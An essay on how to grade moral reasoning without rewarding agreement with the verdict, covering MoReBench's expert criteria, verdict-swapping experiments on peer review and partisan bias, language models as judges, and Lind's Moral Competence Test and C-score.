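### MoReBench and criteria that name no verdict

Criteria avoid these drawbacks because they leave the answer whole. They also differ from the usual tests of language models' moral abilities. In all but one of the 69 papers that Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), researchers tested models' verdicts, and in fewer than half they asked for justifications.

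*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, October 2025) grades moral reasoning in this way on 1,000 dilemmas. In about 59% of them a person wants advice, and in the rest an AI system must decide for itself what to do. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma, and a second expert reviewed each dilemma's criteria.

Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). The experts also assigned each criterion to one of five dimensions. The last column below shows the average share of criteria that 14 models satisfied.

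| Dimension | What it covers | Share of all criteria | Satisfied by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Finding the relevant considerations and assumptions | 38.6% | 52.7% |
| Clear process | Setting out the reasoning clearly, with support | 13.1% | 53.6% |
| Logical process | Explaining how the considerations interact and how much each one matters | 24.2% | 47.9% |
| Helpful outcome | Clarifying the available actions and what they would lead to | 16.1% | 50.1% |
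| Harmless outcome | Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% | 81.1% |

These averages come from the scores the paper lists for each model. The paper's text gives lower figures for all five dimensions, including 41.5% for logical process and 77.5% for harmless outcome. In both sets of figures, the models did best at avoiding harmful advice and worst at logical process, the dimension that includes weighing.

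A language model, GPT-oss-120b, graded each response by answering yes or no for each criterion. The researchers compared its answers with human experts' judgments on 7,176 pairs of a response and a criterion. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false matches, was about 76 out of 100 in its worst category. The experts didn't always agree with each other either, with a kappa of 0.75.

The main results are for thinking traces, the reasoning a model produces before its final answer. Larger models often scored lower than smaller ones from the same company. Smaller models may spell out more steps, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion. When Chiu and colleagues adjusted for length, the largest model led in most families. They also told models which moral theory to use on a separate set of 150 dilemmas, and models did best with Kantian ethics and utilitarianism.

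Scores barely correlated with results in mathematics and coding or on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the answers they prefer. The Chatbot Arena result suggests that the criteria measure something other than popularity, but it comes from only a few models, and the site's users vote on all kinds of questions.

The models in the study are now about a year old. In a June 2026 reanalysis, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar attribute part of the models' apparent weakness to the wording and coverage of the criteria.

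Models first did the experts' task of writing criteria for a dilemma. On 100 dilemmas, lists by three leading models captured 84% to 89% of the content of the experts' lists, although the same models' ordinary answers had scored only 68% to 72%. The models could evidently name many considerations they had left out of their answers. However, writing a good list of criteria doesn't require reaching a verdict, so it demands less than weighing the criteria.

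Zhu and Lazar then paired 5,181 expert criteria with model-written criteria that made the same or a closely related point. On the same responses, the judge marked the expert versions as met 81.4% of the time and the model versions 89.4%. One dilemma concerns a student who wants to take a German shepherd to college. The expert's criterion requires the response to "honestly" assess whether a small dormitory room is "suitable and humane" for a large, active dog, while the model's requires it to consider the dog's welfare and the suitability of campus life. The judge decided that the same response met the model's criterion but not the expert's.

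Finally, they applied *MoReBench*'s own instruction that most good responses should meet a criterion, whatever line of argument they take. GPT-5.4 flagged 44% of the 11,450 public criteria as breaking this rule and rewrote those, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The average score for 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Looser criteria would raise almost anyone's score, so the increase doesn't by itself show that the original criteria were unfair. Two small models both passed 3,780 of the 4,581 rewritten criteria with positive weights, and the gap between the best and worst models narrowed from 11.7 points to 7.6. The new criteria may be fairer but worse at separating good reasoning from adequate reasoning. Language models also did the checking and rewriting, and they may favour wording that suits answers from other language models. A useful test would use both sets of criteria to score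 texts that people had deliberately written at different levels of quality.

### Whether criteria can carry their author's verdict

Zhu and Lazar object that many criteria are too narrow. A narrow criterion can also favour one side. In a dilemma about whether to take medication that a therapist recommends, one expert's criterion gave credit for explaining that refusing would leave the therapist without a clear way to proceed. Another criterion gave credit for saying that ignoring a therapist's advice sets a bad precedent. Both points are reasons to take the medication, so a good answer that advises against it could easily omit them and lose marks.

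The rewritten second criterion requires an answer to address both the significance of the therapist's recommendation and the user's reasons for hesitating, so an answer on either side could meet it. Making the criteria more general may therefore also have made some of them more neutral, although Zhu and Lazar didn't test for this.

Some criteria could openly favour a verdict. Chiu and colleagues allowed experts to specify the answer that the reasoning should reach, mainly when an AI system had to act or when all reasonable arguments led to one conclusion. They asked reviewers to remove controversial moral assumptions and to check that any list of criteria that took a stance also covered the other side. But reviewers could keep a stance if they believed the behaviour in question was always wrong. This exception is probably sensible for the town that wants to drive out a family, but in Lena's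 case it would put the expert's verdict into the score.

The published criteria for another dilemma show that an author can stay neutral. A climbing team must decide whether to continue its research expedition after one member, Alex, shows signs of altitude sickness. Four criteria, with weights totaling 10, cover the dangers of continuing. Five more, totaling 12, cover the costs of turning back or the wishes of Alex's friend Maya, who wants to continue. An answer also gets 3 points for a clear conclusion, whichever option it chooses. A researcher could check any list like this by adding up the weights on each side, although people may disagree about where some items belong.

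Chiu and colleagues tested for favouritism more directly. They randomly assigned a conclusion to each of 30 dilemmas. Six experts wrote arguments of low, medium and high quality for those conclusions, and five others wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite ones. The criteria separated the three quality levels. The high-quality arguments averaged 0.53 for the assigned conclusions and 0.55 for the opposite ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

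This is good evidence that the criteria respond to quality, but it doesn't rule out favouritism within each dilemma. Suppose the criteria favour the assigned conclusion by 0.2 in 15 dilemmas and the opposite conclusion by 0.2 in the other 15. The two averages would be equal, even though every list was biased. Because the researchers assigned the conclusions at random, biases in different directions would tend to cancel in this way. A stronger test would use several arguments of known quality on each side of each dilemma and measure the size of the gap in each one.

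For Lena's case, a researcher could also ask two experts, one from each side, to agree on the list. The expert who favours telling might propose "notes that the friend may feel betrayed if she learns that Lena knew". The expert who favours silence could ask to replace it with "considers how the friend may react to either choice".

### Grading five parts of an answer

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, divided moral competence into five components and asked people to compare answers on each one. The components are:

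1. identifying the morally relevant features of a case
2. judging how important each feature is
3. giving reasons why the features matter
4. combining the reasons into a clear conclusion
5. recognising what further information would help

In the first experiment, six language models and members of the public answered these questions about 12 cases from published research. Then 590 raters compared pairs of responses. No model did significantly worse than the public on any component, and GPT-4o did significantly better on every component except forming a clear conclusion.

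The second experiment used 12 new cases that mixed relevant features with irrelevant details. It added professional philosophers to the comparison and had 586 raters. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model did significantly worse than the public at identifying relevant features. Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing them. No group differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or forming conclusions, and the philosophers did no better than the public on any component.

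Kilov and colleagues do not describe hiding conclusions from raters or recording the raters' own verdicts, so raters' agreement with a conclusion could have influenced every comparison. Agreement could also have affected which human answers the raters saw, because the researchers picked the best response to each case partly for how persuasive they found its justifications.

Still, raters' agreement with the verdicts seems unlikely to explain the pattern in the second experiment. If raters had mainly rewarded verdicts they shared, the question about conclusions should have shown the largest differences, but it showed none. This is only suggestive, because raters judged whose conclusion was clearer, not whose was right.

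Respondents answer the five questions separately, so it would be easy to show raters the conclusion only after they have compared the features, weights and reasons. The weights would still give clues to the conclusion. A respondent who gives 60 of the 100 points to the friend's right to know and 10 to the risk that Lena is mistaken probably concludes "tell her".

### Comparing only answers with the same verdict

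Another way to control for raters' agreement with the verdict is to leave it visible but compare only answers that share it. When Toledo and colleagues asked annotators to compare about 14,000 pairs of arguments, they paired only arguments from the same side, to reduce bias from the annotators' opinions. Annotators chose the argument they thought most people would prefer to use for that side.

In the simple rating model, comparing answers that reach the same verdict keeps raters' opinions from affecting the difference between scores. Suppose two answers both tell Lena to speak. A rater who favours telling adds a point to both, and a rater who favours silence adds nothing to either, so the difference between the scores is the difference in quality. The verdict doesn't need to be masked, so leakage isn't a problem and raters can judge whether the reasoning supports the verdict.

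Annotators also agreed more when they compared pairs of arguments (kappa 0.42) than when they judged arguments one at a time and were told to disregard their own opinions (kappa 0.1). Part of this improvement comes from the choice of pairs, because Toledo and colleagues used only pairs in which the arguments' individual scores differed by at least 0.2. They also matched the arguments in each pair for length, to within 20%.

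The cancellation fails if the agreement effect depends on how an argument is written. Jirschitzka and colleagues found that raters' attitudes influenced ratings of extreme arguments in favour of a position more than ratings of mild ones. Raters who favour telling might therefore give a larger bonus to a forceful answer than to a cautious one with the same verdict.

Same-verdict pairs also can't show whether X is better reasoned than Y, because X and Y reach different verdicts. A researcher could rank ten answers that recommend telling, separately rank ten that recommend silence, and still not know whether the best answer in one list is better than the worst in the other. Toledo and colleagues' individual scores put both sides on one scale, but they also let the rater's opinion of the verdict affect the score, which the pairs were meant to prevent.

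Comparisons between models lose data for the same reason. The two models that gave the majority's verdict in 40 and 25 of 50 dilemmas agreed with each other in at most 35, and perhaps in as few as 15. The researcher would have to drop the rest, which are the cases where the models' reasoning led them to different conclusions.

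## Giving the same reasoning opposite verdicts

Unlike masking, swapping allows raters' opinions to affect their scores and measures that effect. The researcher prepares two versions of an answer, with the same or matched reasoning but opposite verdicts, and randomly assigns each rater one version to grade.

### What random assignment adds

Suppose 140 raters record beforehand that Lena should tell her friend, and 60 record that she should keep quiet. Half of each group, chosen at random, reads a version of the reasoning that ends "Lena should tell her", and the other half reads the same reasoning ending "Lena should say nothing". The two halves of the 140 will differ in age, caution and everything else only by chance. If the half that read "tell her" scores the reasoning a point higher, the verdict caused the difference.

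Stratifying by agreement can't support that conclusion, because raters who agree with the verdict may also differ from those who disagree in other ways, such as how much they like cautious writing. When only the verdict is swapped, that preference affects both versions equally.

Swapping the verdicts also provides a way to measure the agreement effects that the two equations for X and Y left unknown. If the two versions are equally well reasoned, the difference in quality (*D*) is 0, so any difference between a group's scores for them is its agreement effect, which is *T* for raters who favour telling and *S* for raters who favour silence. A researcher who found a *T* of 1.5 and an *S* of 3.5 could apply these values to the panel's scores for X and Y and conclude that X is better by half a point. This assumes that the effects are as large for X and Y as for the swapped text.

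Each rater should see only one version, since anyone who saw both would notice that the reasoning was the same and probably give them the same score. The researcher can therefore estimate the verdict's average effect across a group, but not its effect on any one rater.

### Experiments with swapped results

The results in a research report are easy to swap or mask because the method doesn't depend on them. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, asked 75 referees to review a short manuscript about whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop. The referees were guest reviewers for a journal that promoted behaviourist psychology, and behaviourists denied that rewards had this effect. All the referees read the same introduction and method. For one group, the results supported the behaviourist view. For another, Mahoney exchanged the labels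 on two curves in the graph, along with the matching data, so that the results contradicted it. A third group saw no results and was told that they were still in preparation.

| Average rating (0 to 6) | Results support behaviourism | Results contradict it | No results shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Methodology | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
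| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

The methodology scores differ by 1.8 points for identical procedures. Referees who saw no results gave scores in between, which suggests that welcome results raised scores and unwelcome ones lowered them. But only 12 to 14 referees in each of these groups returned a review, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from each effect. The 1.8-point difference is itself uncertain and could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 3.5 points. Mahoney's printed confidence intervals don't help, because they are centred on his test statistics instead of on the differences.

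The manuscript also contained the accidental mistake that MacCoun mentions. It said the experimenters had randomly divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 25% of the referees who liked the results pointed this out, compared with 71% of those who didn't like them.

Two more groups read ambiguous results with opposite discussion sections, one arguing that rewards had done no harm and the other that they had. Their methodology ratings were almost the same, at 2.5 and 2.7. This comparison is closer to rating a moral answer than the one with swapped results, because a discussion section, like a verdict, draws a conclusion from material the reader can already see. The null result would be more reassuring if the groups had been larger and the referees hadn't recommended rejecting nearly every manuscript of this kind.

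Mahoney assumed that the referees shared their journal's outlook instead of asking them. Any who disagreed with it would have made the difference look smaller. A larger trial, which EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises, didn't depend on referees' opinions. Emerson and colleagues sent each of 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a report, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers gave the positive version higher scores for its methods and found more errors in the no-difference version. The trial measured a general preference for positive findings, which corresponds to a panel whose members all favour the same verdict. According to Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results*, a more recent preregistered experiment also found a preference for significant results, but not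 a huge one.

### Capital punishment and health care

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment, then invited 48 with strong, consistent views, half in favour and half against. These figures come from Guess and Coppock (2020), who also repeated the experiment. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. One study followed murder rates over time, and the other compared states with and without the death penalty. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so both findings rested on the same methods across the whole sample. They also varied the order. Each student saw each method only once, which made it harder to notice that the methods were being swapped between findings.

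The students rated how well the researchers had conducted each study, from −8 to 8.

| | Original: 24 in favour | Original: 24 against | Repeat: 50 in favour | Repeat: 68 against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Difference | +3.1 | −1.8 | +3.2 | −2.8 |

Supporters and opponents of capital punishment each preferred the study that supported their view, both in the original 1979 experiment and when Guess and Coppock repeated it online in 2014. The effect looked much larger among supporters than among opponents in the original, but the gap was considerably smaller in the repeat. The first sample would therefore have been a poor guide to how unequal *T* and *S* were in the second.

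Lord and colleagues also concluded that reading mixed evidence pushed the two sides further apart. Guess and Coppock dispute this because the original experiment showed everyone evidence on both sides and so had no comparison group. When they randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence. As with Gerber and Green's supervisor, a low rating doesn't show that the evidence had no effect.

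The effect can be much smaller. In *Does “putting on your thinking cap” reduce myside bias*, Drummond and Fischhoff (2019) recruited 605 Americans, about half of them supporters of the Affordable Care Act and half opponents. Each read one of two versions of a news article about a study of the law, identical except for the study's result. Readers rated the evidence about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the result suited them. The difference may be small because the participants included people with ordinary as well as strong opinions, and because nobody compared a welcome study with an unwelcome one. For one of the six items in the score, readers judged whether the study reflected the law's true impact, which is closer to judging the study's verdict than its quality.

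Drummond and Fischhoff also gave some readers a test of scientific reasoning before they read the article. The test made them more critical of the evidence but didn't reduce the gap between how they judged welcome and unwelcome results. In a later experiment, the gap narrowed when the researchers also told readers to apply those skills to the article. Raters should therefore practise on moral answers during training, with explicit instructions to grade both sides the same way.

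In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018) combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants to test whether liberals or conservatives show more partisan bias. Ditto (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, defines this bias as rating otherwise identical information more favourably when it supports one's own side. The 2018 paper found it in both groups. This gives some support to treating agreement effects as equal when averaging over many topics, though the effects can differ between the two sides on a single topic.

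### A null result from grading

Musgrave and Rom (2015) tested whether politics affects grading. They asked political science students to write two essays, one on the history and beliefs of the Democratic Party and one on those of the Republican Party, and had teaching assistants grade them. According to Jeffrey Sachs's summary in Daily Nous' *Do Professors Penalize Conservative Students?*, the grades didn't depend on the students' party, the assistants' party or the topic of the essay.

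This is encouraging for raters who mark to a shared standard as part of their job. But it wasn't a strict swap, because the students wrote the two essays separately and the texts differed in more than their subject. A student can also describe what Republicans believe without endorsing it, so a Democrat may find little to reject. X, by contrast, prescribes what Lena should do. A null result only rules out a sizeable effect if enough assistants graded enough essays, and we can't tell from Sachs's summary whether they did.

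### Why moral answers resist swapping

The reasons in X support only one verdict, whereas a study's method can be paired with different results. Suppose a researcher changes only X's ending: "Lena's friend is about to commit to a marriage on the basis of a false belief, and she can still choose to go ahead once she knows. So Lena should say nothing." Raters on both sides will mark this down because the verdict doesn't follow from the reasons.

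Suppose the original reasoning is worth 4 points, a verdict the rater shares adds 1, and a mismatch between reasoning and verdict subtracts 2. Raters who favour telling give the original 5 and the altered version 2, a difference of 3. Raters who favour silence give them 4 and 3, a difference of 1. If the researcher had asked only the first group, she would have reported an agreement effect three times its real size.

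*D* is now the penalty for the mismatch rather than 0, so the researcher again has two equations and three unknowns. She can still recover the average of *T* and *S*, as she could for X and Y: (3 − 1) / 2 = 1. But this assumes that both groups mind the mismatch equally. Someone who likes the verdict may overlook the mismatch or fill in reasons of her own.

### Weighing the same considerations oppositely

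The researcher can write two versions of the reasoning that mention the same considerations on both sides and differ only in which side outweighs the other. Both versions begin, "Lena's friend is about to marry on the basis of a false belief. Telling her may strain the friendship, and Lena may have misread what she saw." One version continues, "The false belief matters more than either risk, so Lena should tell her." The other continues, "Those risks matter more than the false belief, so Lena should say nothing."

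Both versions are coherent and share nearly all their words. Deans-Browne and Singmann's inconsistent arguments had a similar structure, with the same sentences in a different order. The flaw in this method is that weighing considerations is part of reasoning quality. If the false belief does matter more, the first version is better reasoned, and a higher score for it is partly deserved. Raters who reject a verdict will usually also reject the weighing behind it, so the researcher can't separate the effect of agreeing with the verdict from the effect of agreeing with the weighing.

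She can reduce the problem by asking for separate scores. The sentences that identify the considerations are identical in both versions, so if raters who favour telling give them 5.0 in one and 4.4 in the other, the weighing and the verdict have influenced a score that shouldn't depend on them. Mahoney's methodology ratings worked this way. Even so, a thoughtful rater might argue that a recommendation to tell should say more about the risk of a mistake, because Lena can't take back what she says. On that view, the same list of considerations covers one verdict better than the other.

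### Matching separate arguments for quality

The researcher can also write a natural argument for each verdict, instead of reversing one text, and check in advance that the arguments are equally good. She collects perhaps 20 arguments for telling and 20 for silence, has a pretest panel rate them, and pairs arguments from opposite sides that have the same average score. This avoids artificial wording and improves on designs such as Landes and colleagues' opposed advice, in which one side's arguments may have been worse.

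The pretest raters have verdicts too, however. Suppose 70% of them favour telling and 30% favour silence, and each rater adds 1 point to an argument whose verdict they share. An argument for telling that deserves 4 points then averages 4.7. An argument for silence must deserve 4.4 to reach the same average. The researcher believes the two arguments are matched, but the argument for silence is better by 0.4 points.

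In the main experiment, raters who favour telling then give the argument for telling 5.0 and the argument for silence 4.4, while raters who favour silence give them 4.0 and 5.4. The agreement effect appears to be 0.6 in the first group and 1.4 in the second, although it is 1 in both. The average across the two groups is still correct. Using equal numbers from each side in the pretest would repair the match if the effects are the same size in both groups, but the experiment is meant to test whether they are.

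Two separately written arguments also differ in tone, examples and length. A single memorable sentence might determine the result for one pair, so the researcher needs many pairs and should expect results to vary between them.

### Changing the facts of the case

The third way is to keep the reasoning but change a fact in the case, so that the same principle leads to the opposite verdict. In one version, the friend told Lena last year that she would always want to know if a partner cheated, and in the other she said she would never want to know. In both versions, the answer gives the same reasoning: "The friend is the one who has to live with this marriage, so her own wishes about what to know should count for more than Lena's discomfort. She has said what she wants." It then recommends telling the friend in the first version and staying silent in the second.

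Here the weighing is the same in both cases, and the reasoning supports both verdicts equally well. But raters' own verdicts may change with the facts. Suppose that out of 100 raters, 60 would follow the friend's wishes in either case, 25 would want Lena to tell regardless of those wishes, and 15 would want her to keep quiet regardless. The 60 agree with both answers, so their scores can't show whether agreement affects ratings. Only the other 40 agree with one answer and disagree with the other.

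Those 40 are unusual in thinking that the friend's wishes don't settle the matter. They reject the answer's main principle in both versions, though those who like the verdict may be less inclined to say so. The researcher must also record a prior verdict for each version of the case. If she assumes that someone who favours telling in one version also favours it in the other, she will count most of the panel as disagreeing with an answer they accept.

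### Belief, desire and the causal claim

Psychologists have often inferred motivated reasoning from experiments with swapped results. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) argues that this design often can't support the inference.

Random assignment lets a researcher measure the effect of the assignment. Attributing that effect to one particular cause requires a further assumption, called excludability, that assignment affects the outcome only through that cause. Swapping the verdict usually violates this assumption. When a supporter of capital punishment reads that executions don't deter murder, the finding is unwelcome and also conflicts with what she already believes, and she may doubt the study for either reason.

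Tappin and colleagues' objection undermines any claim that the raters scored X as they did because they wanted it to be right. It also means we can't infer irrationality from an agreement effect, since on the Bayesian defence an implausible verdict can be evidence of a hidden flaw in the reasoning. We can't tell from the 1.8-point difference in Mahoney's experiment whether his referees were protecting behaviourism or relying on years of experience in which rewards had worked.

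The claim that the verdict changed the score still holds, as long as the two versions are equally well reasoned. The estimate of how much it changed also holds, because the definition of the agreement effect doesn't depend on motives. This is enough for someone who wants to know whether the ratings of X measure its reasoning.

Here, excludability means that swapping the verdict must not change the quality of the reasoning. Otherwise, the difference in ratings will reflect quality as well as agreement. This condition is hard to meet in the moral variants, and adding raters would not fix the problem.

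To find out whether raters are motivated, researchers need a different experiment. In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola argues that researchers have to manipulate the desire itself and that nobody had yet done so cleanly. In Lena's case, they might promise some raters a small bonus if a later panel sides with telling. The bonus isn't evidence about what Lena should do, so if it raised those raters' scores for X, belief couldn't explain the increase.

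### Language models as raters

Researchers increasingly use language models to grade answers. Unlike a human rater, a model can grade the "tell her" version in one session and the "say nothing" version in another, with no memory of the first. Researchers can therefore measure how much the verdict changes a single rater's scores, and they can repeat the comparison hundreds of times.

She still has to know the model's own verdict, and two recent studies show how difficult that is to record. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models in 23 configurations on 20 moral dilemmas, over 1.35 million trials. A model that answers yes when asked whether it approves of Lena telling should answer no when asked whether it opposes her telling. Models often fail this test, and Huang separated several reasons. A model may be biased towards the word "yes" or "no", or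 towards whichever option is listed first or last. It may also be biased towards the affirmative verdict itself, even when neutral labels such as A and B replace the words. Huang estimated each model's stance separately, from ratings of how acceptable the two courses of action were.

On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a combined word and position bias of 0.91 and almost no preference for the affirmative verdict. GPT-5.6-Luna at its lowest reasoning setting had a combined word and position bias of only 0.08, so it would have passed the usual check of asking the question both ways, but its preference for the affirmative verdict was 0.42. The biases were greatest on dilemmas where a model's stance was close to neutral, which probably include cases like Lena's.

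Huang found that free text avoids much of this trouble. Models answered in their own words, and a separate judge model recorded which course each one had chosen. Judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both scored, and their only disagreements were about whether a response had committed to a choice. Changing the order of the options, using neutral labels and repeating the judgments didn't reverse any choice. Huang also checked difficult cases without seeing the judges' labels, but no second person did. These checks show that a model can reliably read another model's verdict. The judges weren't grading reasoning, so the results don't show whether they would favour an answer that shared their own verdict.

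van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested whether models keep the same verdict when the presentation of a case changes. They took 2,939 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole and had four models, all since superseded, judge the originals and edited versions. Small edits, such as changing a trivial detail, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is about what one would expect from the models' inconsistency on repeated runs. Retelling the same conflict from another point of view altered 24.3%. Verdicts were least stable in ambiguous cases.

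The instructions mattered even more. Some prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, while others reversed the order or placed the instructions elsewhere. Verdicts under these structured prompts agreed only 67.6% of the time. A model's verdict on Lena, recorded with one prompt, may therefore differ from the verdict it would give while grading X. If the recorded verdict is wrong 20% of the time, an agreement effect of 1 point will look like 0.6, because some agreeing scores end up in the disagreeing group and vice versa. The researcher should record the verdict several times, keep the case description identical, and set aside models whose verdicts keep changing.

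Raters may also reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) reports that three leading models matched the majority human judgment on 88% to 89% of 500 ethical questions. But when people and models chose the moral principles behind their judgments on everyday cases, the overlap between a person and a model averaged 0.35 out of 1, compared with 0.42 between two people and 0.69 between two leading models. A model that agrees Lena should tell might still mark X down for relying on a principle the model didn't choose. Since the leading models overlapped more with each other than people did, several models from different companies may behave more like one rater than a varied panel.

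Neither Huang nor van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked models to rate the quality of an argument, so their studies don't directly test whether model judges favour verdicts they share. Grading both versions of Lena's case with one model wouldn't test this either. If a model that favours telling gives that version 5 and the other 4, the extra point could be an agreement effect or a correct judgment that the first is better reasoned. Running it 1,000 times would make the figure more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right. The researcher needs either models that disagree about Lena, just as she needed people on both sides, or a large set of dilemmas with arguments of known quality for both verdicts. With such a set, she could check whether a model scores arguments for its own verdict higher than equally good arguments for the other.

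## Grading arguments for the side one rejects

A researcher can also use a set of arguments of known quality for both verdicts to test the raters. In rejected-side grading, raters grade several arguments for the verdict they reject, and the researcher checks whether the raters' scores rise with the arguments' quality.

Suppose three people who think Lena should tell her friend grade these arguments for silence on a seven-point scale:

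- Weak: "Lena is a private person, so she should say nothing."
- Middling: "The news would upset her friend just before the wedding, so Lena should say nothing."
- Strong: "Lena may have misread what she saw. A false accusation could end an engagement for no reason, and that risk outweighs the harm of a truth that comes out late. She should say nothing."

Ruth gives the three arguments, from weakest to strongest, scores of 1, 2 and 4. Omar gives each a 2, and Ines gives each a 6. Only Ruth's scores rise with quality. Ines likes the arguments far more than Ruth does, but her scores don't distinguish the strong one from the weak one. Omar's don't either, and we can't tell whether he missed the difference or noticed it and refused to reward it.

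The measure should also include arguments for the rater's own side. Edwards and Smith found that people spend longer examining arguments against their beliefs, so some raters may grade the rejected side more accurately than their own.

Grading the other side's arguments is also a different skill from writing them. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, in which people try to state an opposing view so convincingly that judges can't tell them from someone who holds it. Ruth might fail this test because she has never heard how people who favour silence talk. Omar might pass it by repeating their favourite phrases and even their bad arguments, because he only needs to sound typical.

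### Lind's Moral Competence Test

The psychologist Georg Lind built a test around this skill in the 1970s. The Moral Competence Test, formerly the Moral Judgment Test, presents two dilemmas, one set in a workplace and one about mercy killing. After each, participants say whether the main character's decision was right or wrong. They then rate six arguments for the decision and six against it, from −4 (strongly reject) to +4 (strongly accept).

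The six arguments on each side represent the six stages of moral reasoning described by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who believed that people move through them in a fixed order as they mature. The table follows the outline of the stages in Kunka's *Sociopolitical Orientation and Self-Presentation in the Measurement of Moral Judgment* (1985), but the arguments about Lena's case are invented.

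| Stage | What the reasoning appeals to | For telling | For silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power and punishment | Her friend will be furious if she learns that Lena knew. | The fiancé might take revenge. |
| 2 | Mutual self-interest | Her friend would return the favour one day. | Lena may need the fiancé's help at work. |
| 3 | Personal relationships | A good friend is honest. | A good friend doesn't spoil a wedding. |
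| 4 | The good of society as a whole | Marriage depends on people keeping their promises. | Families can't function if outsiders interfere. |
| 5 | The social contract and overall welfare | Everyone gains from a norm of informed choice. | Everyone gains from a norm against unproven accusations. |
| 6 | Universal principles of justice | Every person has a right to shape her life knowing the truth. | Every person has a right to answer a charge before others hear it. |

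Lind credits participants with moral competence if they accept the higher-stage arguments and reject the lower ones on both sides, but not if they accept one side's arguments and reject the other's. A single rating can't show which they are doing. In *From Donders' Dilemma to Objective Internal Assessment*, Lind (2017) imagines two people who both rate a Stage 6 argument +4, one because it supports her opinion and the other because of its moral quality.

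### How the C-score works

The test's main result is the C-score, which runs from 0 to 100. Lind (2021), in *Making Human Traits Visible, Objectively and Validly, through Experimentally Designed Questionnaires*, defines it as the proportion of a person's variation in ratings that comes from the moral quality of the arguments. In symbols:

C-score = 100 × (variance explained by stage) / (total variance of the person's ratings)

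It has nothing to do with the *C* that measures leniency in signal detection.

The table shows three invented raters who have each graded the twelve arguments about Lena.

| How the rater scores | Own side, Stages 1 to 6 | Rejected side, Stages 1 to 6 | C-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only by side | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | −3, −3, −3, −3, −3, −3 | 0 |
| Only by stage | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 100 |
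| By both | −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1 | 56 |

For the third rater, stage changes a score by one of six amounts, from −2.5 to +2.5 in steps of 1. The variance explained by stage is the average of their squares, 2.92. Side adds 1.5 to arguments she agrees with and subtracts 1.5 from the others, for a variance of 1.5² = 2.25. The C-score is therefore 2.92 / (2.92 + 2.25), or about 56%.

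Lind reports that group averages rarely exceed 30, so a C-score of 56 would be exceptional. If each stage added only half a point and the side effect stayed the same, the third rater's C-score would fall to 24.

### What a C-score can hide

The third rater is as good as the second at grading arguments she rejects. Both raise their scores by one point per stage, but the third has a lower C-score because she also favours her own side. The C-score combines a rater's ability to tell the other side's arguments apart with the size of her agreement effect, and a researcher may want to know these separately.

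The C-score also doesn't show on which side a rater is discerning. Suppose one rater scores the arguments on her own side −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, in order of stage, and gives every argument on the other side −3. Another gives every argument on her own side 3 and scores the other side −3, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Both have a C-score of 16, but only the second can grade arguments for the verdict she rejects. To measure that skill, a researcher should calculate how much each rater's scores rise per stage on the rejected side alone.

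Careless raters can outscore careful ones. The 24 ratings can vary around their average in 23 independent ways, five of which are differences between the six stages. Random clicking spreads the variation evenly across all 23, so stage appears to explain 5/23 of it on average. If the researcher uses the simple proportion without correcting for chance, people who click at random get an average C-score of about 22, while a careful partisan who ignores stage gets 0.

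Lind concludes from the low average C-scores that most people judge arguments mostly or entirely by whether they agree with them. That may be true, but the scores don't establish it, because ratings can also vary when a participant is careless, finds one dilemma's arguments better than the other's, or groups moral reasons differently from Kohlberg.

The wording of the task is also a problem, because participants say how far they accept or reject each argument, which isn't the same as grading its reasoning. Someone who thinks Lena should tell might take the Stage 6 argument for silence seriously but reject it because she thinks the friend's right to the truth outweighs it. She would be answering the question correctly, but her answer would lower her C-score. It would be better to ask raters how much each reason supports its verdict, even if other reasons outweigh it.

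### Whether Kohlberg's stages measure quality

The most serious objection is that the test takes its standard of quality from Kohlberg, whose stages classify the kind of reason someone gives, not how well they reason. "Every person has a right to shape her life knowing the truth" is a Stage 6 reason, but it is a bare assertion that ignores the chance that Lena is mistaken. A careful Stage 3 answer about what the two friends have promised each other could be much better reasoned.

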